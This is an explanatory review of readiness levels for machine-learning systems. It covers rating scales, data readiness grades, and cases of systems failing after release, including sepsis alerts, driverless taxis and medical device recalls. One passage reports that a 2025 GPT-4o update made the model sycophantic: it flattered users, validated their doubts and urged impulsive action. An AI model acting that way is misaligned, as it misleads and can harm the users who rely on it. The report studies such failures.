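| Method | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels, single step | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 |
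| AI Watch levels, single step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Unified AIRL, single step | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Unified AIRL, RAIL panel | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

No thesis got the same level from all four methods, and for three theses, including the tomato thesis, the ratings were as much as three levels apart. Much of this disagreement disappears in the averages. The original levels and the single-step unified AIRL both average 4.7, but they match on only three theses.

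The AI Watch rules produced the highest ratings. Under these rules, the model rated a 2009 thesis at level 7, a prototype in its operational environment, because the author had reconstructed one real object with a real camera. The model's output included the caveat that a single object left the method's generality uncertain, but the level stayed at 7. Vasquez and colleagues consider such ratings inflated, since student theses are rarely one step from deployment. This is plausible, but no experts rated the theses, so we can't check the accuracy of any of the four methods, including those that gave lower ratings.

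The panel also made a questionable judgement when it first put a 2024 thesis by Brito at level 7. Its reason was that anybody could use the model online, but Vasquez and colleagues point out that this is not a trial with real users. A separate rule then capped the level at 4. The final rating looks reasonable, but only because the cap happened to correct the mistake.

All four methods used the same language model and the same texts, so the wording of the rules probably explains much of the variation. Vasquez and colleagues used a single random seed and did not measure how much the ratings would change on a second run, so the size of this effect is uncertain. They also described a separate test by Betancourt and colleagues of a language-model assistant that assigns the original levels. The assistant matched expert ratings exactly for four of eight prototypes and came within one level for three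 more. Eight prototypes are too few to establish its accuracy.

### What human reviewers found in medicine

Medical researchers now use readiness levels to summarise whole fields, and their reviews provide some evidence of how often human raters agree. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment* reviews 92 studies of systems that judge a surgeon's technique, mostly from video. Two reviewers independently rated every study and agreed on 62 (67.4%).

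This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the studies ended up at the same level. If two people had assigned levels at random in the final proportions, they would have agreed on about

0.772² + 0.207² + 0.011² + 0.011² ≈ 64%

of the studies. The reviewers may therefore have done little better than chance. This is a rough estimate, since their first ratings could have had a different spread from the final ones. Most of the disagreements were about whether a laboratory test with human participants belonged at level 3 or level 4. The reviewers settled all 30 by discussion and refined their rules along the way.

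The final ratings are also hard to reconcile with the published definitions. Level 5 is for models tested on clinical data or on data from several institutions. The review classes 26 studies as having a clinical test environment, but puts only two studies above level 4. This may be because one of the refined rules keeps a study at level 3 if it relies entirely on existing datasets.

Souei and colleagues used different definitions to rate 239 studies of deep brain stimulation. A study reached level 4 if it used existing patient data and internal tests, level 5 if clinicians could use the system in some form, and level 6 if it used newly collected data and had a stated protocol. When a paper did not give enough detail to choose between two levels, the reviewers assigned the lower one.

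| Level | Deep brain stimulation | Surgical skill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or below | 49 studies (21%) | 71 studies (77%) |
| 4 | 157 (66%) | 19 (21%) |
| 5 | 19 (8%) | 1 (1%) |
| 6 | 14 (6%) | 0 |
| 7 or above | 0 | 1 (1%) |

Research on brain stimulation appears to be a level ahead, but the two reviews define the levels differently, which could explain most of the gap. A model tested only on existing patient data gets level 4 in the first review and level 3 in the second.

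An older review, *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data* (Naseri Jahfari, Tax and colleagues, 2022), defined the levels differently. It adapted a scale from intensive care to rate 55 studies of devices such as smartwatches. It assigned level 3 to the 27 studies that used only public benchmark data, level 4 to studies with their own data, and level 5 to those that also tested on data from a different study. No study reached level 6, which required integration into a health care system. Levels 7 and 8 required clinical trials.

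The next table applies each set of definitions literally to the same evidence.

| Evidence | Deep brain stimulation | Surgical skill | Wearables | Unified AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on one hospital's existing patient data | 4 | 3 or 5 | 4 | 5, if the data represent the intended use |
| Further tests on existing data from a second hospital | 4 | 3 or 5 | 5 | 5, on the same condition |
| Routine use in one hospital, without certification | 8 | 8 or 9 | Not specified | At most 7 |
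| Regulatory clearance or certification | 9 | 8 or 9 | Not specified | 8 |

Some of these conflicts are only differences in numbering. Souei and colleagues based their levels on MLTRL, and Vasquez and colleagues treat MLTRL's level 4 as equivalent to their own level 5. A reader needs to know this to convert between those two scales, so seeing only "level 4" in a summary isn't enough.

The scales disagree more seriously about the top level. On Souei and colleagues' scale, a system can reach level 9 through regulatory clearance alone. In the unified AIRL, certification supports only level 8, and level 9 also requires sustained operation, monitoring for changes in the data and a process for retraining. If several hospitals used a cleared brain stimulation system that nobody monitored, it would be at level 9 on the first scale and level 8 on the second. The unified AIRL has the better rule for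 a learned system, because clearance does not show whether the system still works.

### Which ratings depend on stated inputs?

None of these scales requires developers to state the full input distribution. The defence AIRL comes closest, because assessors can rate the drone's data separately for summer and winter. The unified AIRL requires representative data at level 5 and fixes how broad the claim is, but a single level still applies to all sites within that claim.

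If a hospital replaced the slide scanner in the earlier brain tissue example, a defence-style assessment could record low data readiness for the new images. The level on the unified AIRL would fall only if someone reassessed the system and mentioned the problem in the new description. The system would stay where it was on an AI Watch chart, because its task would be no broader than before.

The wearables review by Naseri Jahfari and colleagues covers the setting in more detail than most. They looked for data from people in daily life and found only five studies that recorded active people in those conditions. They also cite evidence that a person's resting heart rate varies with the season, so a model built on a few months of data may not work as well later in the year.

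Souei and colleagues' levels depend more on how close a system is to clinical use than on whose data it has been tested on. Of 73 studies of stimulators that adjust themselves to the patient, 14 reached level 5 or 6. Only two of the 73 tested their system on patients from another institution, so at least 12 of the 14 reached those levels without such a test.

In their review, models that chose which electrode contact to use remained 96 to 100% accurate at other centres. Models that predicted how patients would respond to treatment fell from 0.87–0.88 to 0.76–0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Both kinds of model could meet the requirements for level 4 with the same sort of internal test, so a hospital could not tell from the level which one was likely to get worse there.

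### Do the extra dimensions improve prediction?

None of these scales has results showing that systems with higher ratings fail less often after release. A proper test would rate a group of systems on both an old scale and a new one before release, follow them in use, and compare how well each set of ratings separated the failures from the successes. The test would have to include successes because minimum scores and caps can only lower a rating or leave it unchanged, so a strict enough scale would appear to predict every failure simply by rating every system at level 1.

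Extra dimensions may also make agreement harder. If two assessors agreed 90% of the time on each of five independent gates, they would agree on all five only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. They could still reach the same final level, because it depends only on the lowest score, but they might do so for different reasons and ask the developers to fix different things.

The case that these scales improve documentation is stronger. In the tomato thesis, the single-step method missed the sentence about the unbalanced validation set, but the RAIL expert that examined only data quality found and quoted it. Browne and Bailey also say a benefit of their checklist is that it makes managers write down how they have dealt with problems such as biased data. A buyer planning winter flights can act on a note that a drone's training images all come from summer, even if nobody knows whether the drone's overall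 readiness level predicts anything.

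## Can the readiness of data be settled once?

Data readiness levels grade whether a dataset is accessible, how valid it is, and how well it suits a stated question. The grades for access and validity usually hold until the dataset or the rules on its use change, although errors and legal problems can come to light years later. Suitability must be reassessed whenever the question or the setting changes. Nobody has shown that any of these grades predicts how a model will perform in a new setting.

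### From hearsay to a stated question

In *Data Readiness Levels*, Lawrence (2017) proposed the grades as a counterpart to NASA's scale. Lawrence argued that data projects overrun because managers do not budget for preparing the data, partly for lack of a shared language to describe its state. The grades are divided into three bands, from C up to A, each with numbered sub-levels in which 1 is the best.

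Band C covers access to the data. At C4 the data are "hearsay", meaning that somebody believes they exist, perhaps because the sales department ought to have a record. To reach C1, the team has to find out whether anyone recorded the data, settle the legal and ethical issues, and convert the files into a form that analysis software can load.

Band B covers validity, or whether the data record what people say they record. Analysts check how missing values appear, whether the units are right, whether the collection was biased, and whether a spreadsheet has turned gene names into dates. By B1 they know the data's limitations. According to Lawrence, reaching B1 is often the most expensive part of a project.

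Band A describes how well data suits a particular question, so no dataset can enter it until somebody has posed one. A gap in the data that ruins one analysis may not matter for another. Lawrence gives the example of a company whose records are at A1 for predicting which customers will leave, but only at B1 for predicting who will respond to a special offer. To reach A1, a team may need to have experts label the data or to collect more.

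A mistake in band B can produce a wrong answer in band A. Two doctoral students working with Lawrence expected malaria rates in different districts of Uganda to be correlated, but found no correlation. For privacy reasons, they had seen only totals for each area. Later, at a United Nations office that had permission to use the health centres' own results, they discovered that whoever compiled the totals had ignored missing values. They reworked the model to allow for this, and the correlation appeared.

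Lawrence called the bands a rough outline and described only C4, C1, B1 and A1. Two assessors who disagreed about whether a dataset was at B2 or B3 would have no definition to consult.

### Hospital records, from C4 to A1

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home. A manager says the records office must have ten years of discharges, which puts the data at C4. The team finds that the first four years are on paper. It gets approval to use the other six and exports them as a table, which brings the data to C1.

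The table lists 10,000 stays, of which 1,900 were followed by another within 30 days, a readmission rate of 19%. Then a clerk explains that moving a patient to another ward closes one record and opens a new one, and 1,000 of the apparent readmissions turn out to be transfers. Joining these records leaves 9,000 stays and 900 readmissions, so the correct rate is 10%. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a guide for clinical researchers, warns against this confusion and advises teams to define in advance whether a record represents a patient, an admission or a visit. Once the team has also dealt with duplicates and documented the missing values, the data are at B1.

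For band A, the team has to state exactly what it wants to predict, which is which patients will return to any hospital within 30 days, using only what staff know at discharge. The hospital's own records miss patients who went elsewhere, so the team adds records from neighbouring hospitals after checking them in the same way. These add 180 readmissions and raise the readmission rate to 12%. The team also removes the final diagnosis codes, because clerks enter them days after the patient leaves. The data are now at A1 for this question.

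### What each change reopens

If the hospital changes the question, the team has to assess the data against band A again. Suppose the hospital now wants to know which patients would benefit from a nurse's visit at home. The records are as accurate as before, so they stay at B1. But if the hospital has never offered such visits, the team cannot learn their effect from its records. The team might need to run a trial, and the trial's data would start in band C.

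A new coding system mainly requires the team to reassess band B. The old table is unaffected, but a code for heart failure may now cover different patients, so the team has to check what the new records mean. It also has to return to band C if its export program cannot read them. Combining old and new records creates a new dataset, which Lawrence wants assessed even if each part has already passed. Finally, the team has to reassess band A, because the model's inputs may no longer mean what they did in training.

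Even an improvement in record-keeping can change the data a model receives. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, a review of hospital data, cites a study of HIV care in Rwanda. Viral load results were present in 26.7% of records with automated alerts to staff, compared with 11.9% without them.

A change in the patients is harder to assign to a band. Suppose a nearby hospital closes and its older patients start coming to this one. The old records are still accessible and accurate. Under Lawrence's scheme, band A should be reassessed, but only if the question specified which patients it was about. If the question was recorded only as "predict readmission", it has not changed, and the data appear to remain at A1.

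Olsson and Sahlgren (2021), in *We Need to Talk About Data*, adapted the bands for projects that analyse text and require data to be representative of the task before it can leave band B. Under their version, the new patients would mean assessing the data against band B again. Two teams using different versions could therefore agree on everything that had happened at the hospital and still record different grades.

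Data may also need to be reassessed in bands C and B even when nobody has changed it or its use. *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned images released in 2022. After researchers found illegal content in it, its publisher withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024. The publishers of ERA5, a global weather record going back to 1940, had to issue a corrected version after finding errors in the stratospheric temperatures for 2000 to 2006.

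### What later tools measure

Olsson and Sahlgren's guide consists of fifteen questions, such as whether the team has lawful access to the data and whether everyone agrees on the project's objective. The possible answers are "yes", "partially", "no" and "don't know", which counts as the worst. The result describes the project at a "specific point-in-time". Olsson and Sahlgren find band A the most elusive because it needs attention whenever the goal changes.

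Other developers have automated parts of the assessment. *Data Readiness Report* (2020) proposes a document that accompanies a dataset and records its quality and every transformation applied to it. Such a record might have revealed the problem with the Ugandan totals much earlier.

The AI Data Readiness Inspector (AIDRIN) measures problems such as missing values and duplicates. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), it also estimates how unevenly the data represent different classes and how easily someone could identify the people in them. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026) says that much of AIDRIN's assessment checks descriptions supplied by the user instead of measuring the data. According to *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (2026), AIDRIN's measures also assume the data are in tables, which rules out much scientific data. That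 paper's tool, REDI, scores a dataset before and after preparation and reports the improvement.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SciHorizon-DataEVA*, used AI agents to score about 80 scientific datasets. One of their measures, how much of the relevant range of conditions the data include, is particularly important for deployment. But a high overall score can hide poor coverage. A dataset on turbulent heat flux scored 85.7 out of 100 overall and only 10 for its coverage of conditions. NASA's weakest-link rule is meant to prevent this kind of averaging.

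Majithia and colleagues at the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, take the publisher's point of view. They set out thirteen criteria for a dataset, its documentation and the infrastructure around it, and apply them to three datasets.

| Dataset | Met | Partly met | Not met | Not applicable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-2B (part of the cleaned image collection) | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Not AI-ready |
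| Human insulin entry in the Protein Data Bank | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 | AI-ready |
| ERA5 weather record | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AI-ready |

The insulin entry passed although it fully met fewer criteria than the images did. Majithia and colleagues attribute the difference to the images' poor documentation, but they give no rule for turning thirteen ratings into a verdict. The verdict also has little to do with whether the data can produce a capable model, since developers trained Stable Diffusion, one of the first popular image generators, on the original LAION collection. The criteria mainly show how easily and responsibly other people can use a dataset, and do not require anyone to state a question. Majithia and colleagues do treat readiness as an ongoing commitment, and want publishers to record versions and respond to users' reports.

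In *Data and AI for science*, a paper for the International Science Council, Norori, Albornoz and McBride (2025) come closer to asking how long a grade lasts. They note that data can lose relevance as they age and conditions change, and recommend using this "shelf life" to decide when to retrain models, but do not explain how to estimate it. One partial answer is to look for change within the data already collected. *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) extends band A to include shifts over the collection period. If the hospital's patients had been getting older for six years, its analysts could see the trend and expect it to continue, but the data would not show a sudden change after the last record.

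### Does a high grade predict a better model?

Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct test in *Development of a quantitative index system*. They built a quality score for hospital records from 33 indicators, weighted by expert opinion. They then scored the records of five groups of intensive-care patients and trained three kinds of model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Higher scores went with better predictions.

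This is weak evidence, because a correlation across five groups has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The groups with better records may also have had patients whose sepsis was easier to predict. All the records came from one hospital between 2001 and 2012, so the test could not show whether high-scoring data produce a model that works elsewhere. Timeliness makes up 23% of the score, but it appears to measure how promptly and how often staff recorded the data, so records from 2012 could still get full marks for it today.

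*DREAMER* (Ahangaran, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ties its readiness score to model accuracy. Its program trains models on random parts of a table and weights five quality measures by how well they predict the models' accuracy. It then searches for the part of the table with the highest score, and can discard up to 20% of the rows and half of the columns. This may well improve accuracy on the remaining rows. But if the discarded rows belong to patients with unusual records, the hospital will still have to make predictions for patients like them.

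Experiments in which researchers deliberately damage data give firmer evidence that quality matters. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* (2022) found that missing values, inaccurate inputs and wrong labels did the most harm, and that performance fell more than in proportion to the damage. In *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026), poor training data sometimes made classifiers break down entirely. *A Novel Metric for Measuring Data Quality in Classification Applications (extended version)* (Jouseau, Salva and Samir, 2023) proposes a measure of quality based on how performance changes as the data deteriorate. These results show that bad data can ruin a model, but not that a model trained on data with a high readiness grade will do better in use than one trained on data with a middling grade.

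Most developers of readiness scores have not tested whether higher scores go with better results. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets*, scored 21 building-industry datasets between 0.720 and 0.964 and acknowledged that they did not check this. *Development and initial validation of a data quality evaluation tool* describes a single score for maternity records, developed with data from nine hospitals, and leaves its relationship with clinical usefulness for later work.

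Hou and colleagues report that, on four of their thirty attributes, reviewers confirmed 90.5% of a program's suggested scores, but only 76.2% for whether a dataset comes with what people need to evaluate a model. Agreement is easier when reviewers check suggested scores than when they score the datasets independently.

### Data that nobody has collected yet

A grade calculated only from the data a team already holds cannot show where a model trained on those data will work, however good the indicators are. Suppose two hospitals buy the same readmission model, and it works in one and fails in the other. The training data were the same for both, so the grade was too, and the buyers could not have used it to predict which hospital would have the problem.

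Models can fail severely on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five kidney disease prediction models on a second group of patients from a different database. None passed a checklist for deployment, and the best scored 4 out of 16. All five failed on separating ill patients from healthy ones in the second group.

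Cleaning the training data can even make it less like the data the model receives in use. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance on Tabular Data* reports that missing values hurt classifiers most when their training data had none. If the hospital's team filled in every missing value before training, the dataset would get a better grade for completeness, but the model might perform worse on live records, which still have missing values.

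A team can narrow the problem by naming the hospital and its patients in the question and checking the data against a recent sample from there. This makes band A much more informative, but only up to the date of the sample. After that date, an assessor can judge only whether the organisation is prepared for change. Browne and Bailey explain that the data gate in the defence AIRL requires a way to obtain new data as conditions change. Olsson and Sahlgren ask whether the organisation can handle more data after the project ends, and advise planning when it will need newly labelled examples. According to *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data*, existing monitoring tools record shifts in incoming data but do not use them to measure readiness.

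### Planning and budgets

Lawrence proposed these grades for planning work, so it may seem unfair to criticise them for failing to predict performance. In one of the paper's imagined conversations, bringing a dataset to B1 costs $100,000, which is spread over four further studies that need the same data. In another, a project fails because it hired statisticians and gave them data-access work that software engineers would have done better. A manager making such decisions needs to know the current state of the data, so a grade can be useful even if it later goes out of date.

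The evidence that the grades improve planning is anecdotal, as Lawrence acknowledges. One of the paper's two case studies is not very encouraging. Lawrence expected to bring the records of 3,198 conference papers from C4 to C1 in some idle hours at a weekend, but it took about six working days, even though Lawrence had already come up with the levels. Norori and colleagues say it is unclear how much researchers use the various assessment tools.

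Olsson and Sahlgren report that their questions have helped them deal with some problems in advance. An early conversation could catch the kinds of failure they describe. One team assumed its data were in the public domain, but they turned out to be a licensed news feed. In another project, staff held back data despite instructions from management, and Olsson and Sahlgren mention fear of losing jobs as a possible obstacle. A third project had excellent text but no plan for labelling it, so the team had to use a different method.

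Nobody has compared projects that used the grades with projects that did not. But the fifteen questions take very little effort to ask, and Olsson and Sahlgren recommend asking them at the start of a project and again before the first experiments. The hospital could use the bands in the same way, by setting aside time and money to recheck its records when the new diagnosis codes arrive.

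## Which systems failed after approval or release, and what had changed?

Learned systems have failed in service because their inputs changed, somebody moved them to a new site, the developer updated them, or nobody had tested them for that use. A change in the inputs, site or software can make a system lose a readiness level it had earned. A system that nobody tested for a use never earned the level for that use, so its failure there reflects a poor assessment rather than a loss of readiness. Several of the best-known failures probably belong to this last group, and others are hard to place because nobody has established the cause.

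None of the systems in the table had a published readiness level. "Lost" means the system failed to do a job it had done acceptably earlier or elsewhere.

| Cause | Case | Who had allowed the use | Was readiness lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs | Sepsis alerts in Michigan, 2020 | The hospital | Yes |
| Changed inputs | Waymo taxis in a San Francisco power cut, 2025 | California regulators | Yes, briefly |
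| New site | The same sepsis model, before the pandemic | The hospital | Partly |
| Update | GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI | Yes, for about four days |
| Use not covered by the evidence | Cruise taxi after a collision, 2023 | California regulators | No |
| Use not covered by the evidence | Waymo taxis in freeway roadworks, 2026 | California regulators | Probably not |
| Unknown | Waymo taxis and school buses, 2025–26 | Waymo | Unknown |

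### Inputs that changed in service

Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. It was sold without regulatory clearance, and each hospital decided whether to use it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts that began when the COVID-19 pandemic changed which patients were in the hospital. The model had not changed. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version had fixed coefficients, the numbers that determine how much each measurement adds to a patient's score.

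*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35% as the hospitals cancelled routine care. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The researchers did not check how many alerts were right. COVID-19 patients were often very ill, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified.

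Inputs can also change for a day or two. In December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut, and the company suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm. So many cars sent requests at once that the responses were delayed. A test of a single car would not have revealed this problem. A readiness level that tracked the cars' performance exactly would have dropped and recovered within days.

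### The same model in another hospital

The sepsis model had done badly in Michigan even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own tests, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold that Epic recommended, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

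The move to a new hospital explains only part of this gap. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also points to how Epic built and tested the model. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors usually order when they already suspect an infection. A model that reacts to the order can score well without giving the doctor any new information. Epic also tested the model against labels that did not follow the clinical definition of sepsis. Epic's evidence would therefore have been weak even for the hospitals that supplied the data.

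*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the sepsis model's first version, in which AUCs ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, starting when each system switched it on. It did better than the first version at every site. The table shows how it performed when they set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Scores run from 0 to 100.

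| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

All four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients, but a score of 14 in Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

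Michigan's results also leave out the 30% of its sepsis patients who met the definition within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that period. The model therefore gave advance warning for about 42 of every 100 Michigan sepsis patients, or 60% of the 70 who remained.

According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. Tests published four years earlier had shown that it performed poorly, but regulators had never approved it, so there was no approval to withdraw.

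Breast screening gives a clearer example of how a new site can change a system's performance, although the evidence comes from stored images, not live use. De Vries and colleagues ran a commercial product on three years of images from one British region (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, 2023). With a threshold fixed in advance, the product would have called back 48% of women for more tests, compared with about 5% in normal practice. A threshold based on local images reduced this to 13%.

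Then the region upgraded the software on its X-ray machines, and the product's call-back rate roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. The MLTRL card for the brain tissue system includes a warning that a new scanner would require retraining. An upgrade to an existing machine is easier to miss, because a hospital may regard it as routine maintenance and not tell the AI's developer.

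### An update under the same name

In about a year, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without changing the model's name. The company's own staff decided when each version was ready. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

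The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To guard against this kind of problem, NASA rates an assembly lower than its parts until engineers have tested them together.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and most signs from a small trial suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It finished the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the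 previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update caused the model's sycophancy, since the previous version was more balanced. OpenAI did not catch the fault because it had no test for it. In its account, OpenAI does not say how much more sycophantic the model became, so outsiders cannot judge how far its readiness fell.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If a school had assessed ChatGPT in March and approved it for pupils, its assessment would have been out of date for four days in April, even though the name on the screen was the same.

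### Situations missing from the tests

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must find that a company has tested its driverless taxis enough to show that they pose no "unreasonable risk" before it issues a permit to deploy them. The rules don't define that phrase, as the technology law blog Inside Global Tech points out.

Cruise had a California deployment permit in October 2023, when a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to a California State Assembly document, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and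 its permit to test without a driver. No change in the streets or the software explains the accident. Evidently nobody had checked the software's rule for what to do after a collision with a person trapped under the car.

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks looks similar. It recalled thousands of taxis in 2026 after some drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones, as CBS News reports in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A recall of driverless taxis is often a software update. Waymo's cars continued to enter roadworks after the recall. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout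 the United States.

About a week later, Waymo filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from this fault but had no remedy ready (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). The second came after a collision in which a taxi had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

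Roadworks and police officers were on the roads long before Waymo's cars, so a change in the inputs is an unlikely explanation. A software update could have made the cars worse at handling them, but there is no published evidence that one did. Most likely, Waymo's tests included too few closures of this kind.

The DMV's response was more precise than a single readiness level would have allowed. California approves driverless taxis for an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system is meant to work, so the DMV could remove freeways from Waymo's permit and leave the cars on city streets. The domain can also grow. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the department enlarged Waymo's area in November 2025, and CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the state's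 utilities commission approved a safety plan for a larger area and a new vehicle.

Tests of language models can similarly leave out the intended use. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are nearly tied. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

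The index had been a better guide to the previous versions. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). These tasks come from one organisation, so another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite ranking. Neither model got worse after release, but an employer who treated them as equally ready because of their index scores would have been wrong about this work.

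### Waymo and the school buses

In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus that was flashing its red lights and had its stop arm out. Every US state requires drivers to stop for such a bus. Federal regulators do not approve driving software before release, so Waymo itself had decided that its cars were ready for roads with school buses.

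Waymo found a software fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now handled buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo turned down a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

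Waymo taxis continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

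In this case the software stopped and sent a sensible question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. Assessing the readiness of the software alone would not have revealed this problem. Browne and colleagues' defence AIRL has a separate gate for human readiness, which could at least have prompted someone to test the remote workers.

In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The update did not eliminate the problem, but it may have had some effect. The incidents after the update span almost a whole year, compared with the first few months of one school year for those before it, and Waymo's fleet grew during 2026. To compare the two periods, investigators would need to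 know how many stopped buses the cars met in each.

It is also unclear whether the cars ever handled school buses reliably. The fault could have been there since Waymo started its service in Austin, in which case the original evidence was incomplete, or an earlier update could have removed an ability the cars once had. The accident investigators had not determined a cause when they published their preliminary report.

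### Recalls of medical devices

Individual cases cannot show how common failures are, but two studies matched the United States' public list of AI-enabled medical devices against its database of recalls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of these devices through a route called 510(k), which requires a product to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require new tests on patients.

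| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Timing | 43.4% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices had a recall within 458 days |

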